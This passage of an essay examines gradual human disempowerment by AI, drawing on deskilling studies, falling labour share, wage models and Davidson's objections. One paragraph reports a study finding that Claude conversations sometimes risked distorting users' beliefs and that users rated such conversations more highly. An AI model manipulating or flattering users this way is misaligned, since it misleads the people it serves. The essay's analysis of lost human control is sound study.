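Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. According to HMP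 Global Learning Network, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, and AI exposure still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

That is a surprisingly large decline for experienced doctors in three months. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that factors other than AI may have contributed. For example, the clinics carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies after they introduced AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

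Randomised experiments give better evidence about cause. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

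In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and that difference could easily have been chance. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally learned more than those who just had it write the code. The experiment was small, lasted a single session and tested people immediately afterwards.

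Both experiments measured learning, whereas the Polish study measured a skill people already had. Together they suggest that AI can harm skills, but that much depends on how people use it. An assistant that just gives the answer is often more convenient for an employee with a deadline. If beginners stop learning a trade, the experts who can check the machines will eventually retire without replacements. Society would then depend on its machines somewhat as a mitochondrion depends on its cell, outside which it can no longer live.

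### What the fall in workers' share of income shows

If the economy needs people less, a smaller share of its income should go to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, the pay and benefits of American employees were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, but its figure is slightly higher because it covers only part of the economy and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed.

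AI probably explains only a small part of the fall. Workers' share by the second measure stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That was two decades before ChatGPT, and even now only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker trade unions and the growth of very profitable firms with few employees. According to Reuters, Barr sees "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, though he thinks it may already be replacing some younger and less experienced ones.

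Workers' share of income can also fall while they get richer. Suppose wages and all other income start at 50 each. If wages grow by 3 per cent and other income by 6 per cent, workers' share falls from 50 to 49.3 per cent. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits have reached a record share of income. An AI investment boom could contribute to this by raising chip makers' profits without replacing workers elsewhere.

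For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Those figures would be harder to collect than the labour share, but they would be much better evidence of lost influence.

### Whether comparative advantage would protect workers

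Some economists think people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The economist Noah Smith argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion). He imagines computing power that could provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour. A human doctor could provide only $200 worth of care in that hour. It still makes sense for her to see the patient, because using AI would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

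Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, but this does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 100 letters in an hour, while a person can produce one design or ten letters. In the time each takes to write ten letters, the AI could produce ten designs and the person only one, so her comparative advantage is in letters. The AI can write ten letters in six minutes, and an employer will not pay her more for an hour's work than those six minutes cost. If AI time costs $200 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If the price falls to $20, she still has the same comparative advantage but can earn at most $2 an hour. She would then make at most $20 in a ten-hour day, which is too little to live on if food and rent cost $50 a day.

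Smith replies that AI time need not become cheap, even if it is abundant. More AI makes society richer, and richer people find more uses for it, which keeps its price up. This works if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting what people need. Computing power could be such a limit, but energy and land could not, because people need them to live. Smith gives the example of horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived but lost the competition for urban land. He expects governments to step in before AI prices people out of energy or food. They may well do so, but the economic defence then depends on people still having political influence.

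Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows why land matters. His model gives total output as:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here L is labour, including AI that can do any human job, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c. With illustrative exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half, so A would have to double to keep wages level.

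Barnett thinks innovation could manage this for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. He guesses a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He stresses that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. In his *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a worker can earn up to the cost of the computing power needed to replace her, and average wages end up higher than they were before AI could do all work. He and Barnett disagree mainly because Restrepo's model has no fixed supply of land that people and machines compete for. Even so, workers' share of income in the model shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. If all human work equalled one unit of computing power and machines supplied 99 units, workers would receive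 at most 1 per cent of income.

People could lose influence even if Restrepo is right about wages. If an employer pays a worker exactly what it would cost to replace her, the employer loses nothing when she leaves. She could be well paid and still have no bargaining power, because her employer could respond to a strike by buying more computer time.

### Ownership, votes and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, gives a fuller reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if human wages disappear, people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. He expects power to end up with a small number of people. As long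 as AI does what people want, he does not see how the leaders of a few governments and companies would lose control. He guesses that such a loss of control is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it gives most people little reason to expect that they would keep it. Ownership protects people who own something and whose government enforces their right to it, and the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 per cent of the country's shares.

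Ownership can also become a formality. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, kings mostly lost that power through open and often bloody struggles, so their example isn't evidence that the owners of AI would lose control without noticing.

Votes and laws protect people as long as officials, judges and police carry them out even when their superiors would prefer otherwise. If machines did these jobs, they would need to put the law above their superiors' orders, because machines that always obeyed would make a coup easier.

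Davidson's best point is that a powerful and honest AI could warn people that they were losing influence and help them agree on what to do. Because the process is gradual, they would also have time to learn from early mistakes. The AI would help only if it served the person who asked rather than the company or ministry that runs it, and if that person listened and still had some way to act on the advice.

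Some evidence suggests that people do not always want honest advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to rate conversations that carried this risk more highly than others. The paper also warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. People could then lose influence while a person still appeared to be in charge of every project.

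Davidson also asks why handing decisions to AI would be bad if AI made better ones. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett suggests that a peaceful loss of power could be good, as it was when the aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution. But aristocrats kept the rights everyone else had, and they lost influence to other people, many of whom gained votes and better lives. People may reasonably let a better doctor choose their treatment, but they are much safer if they can change doctors.

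### The choices people would have to make

This path to losing control does not require machines to have any human-like traits. They don't need consciousness, emotions, ambition or a fear of death, and they don't need goals that last beyond the task in front of them. It does require people to make a series of choices:

- employers replace workers and let AI decide what to buy, build and sell;
- workers and schools stop teaching skills that machines have;
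- governments replace officials and soldiers who could refuse an order;
- voters and legislators allow this without securing incomes and rights that do not depend on anyone's needing human labour.

Most of these choices would look sensible to the people who made them. A hospital that uses a more accurate machine saves lives, and a minister who replaces slow officials with machines may win votes.

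Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing income from AI and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They admit that limits on AI will probably be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs people, the more reason they have to get around it. A country that kept human judges, officials and soldiers might also fall behind a rival that replaced them with AI. Countries have agreed to limit weapons when each could check the other's compliance, but counting missiles is much easier than finding out how many decisions a foreign ministry leaves to software.
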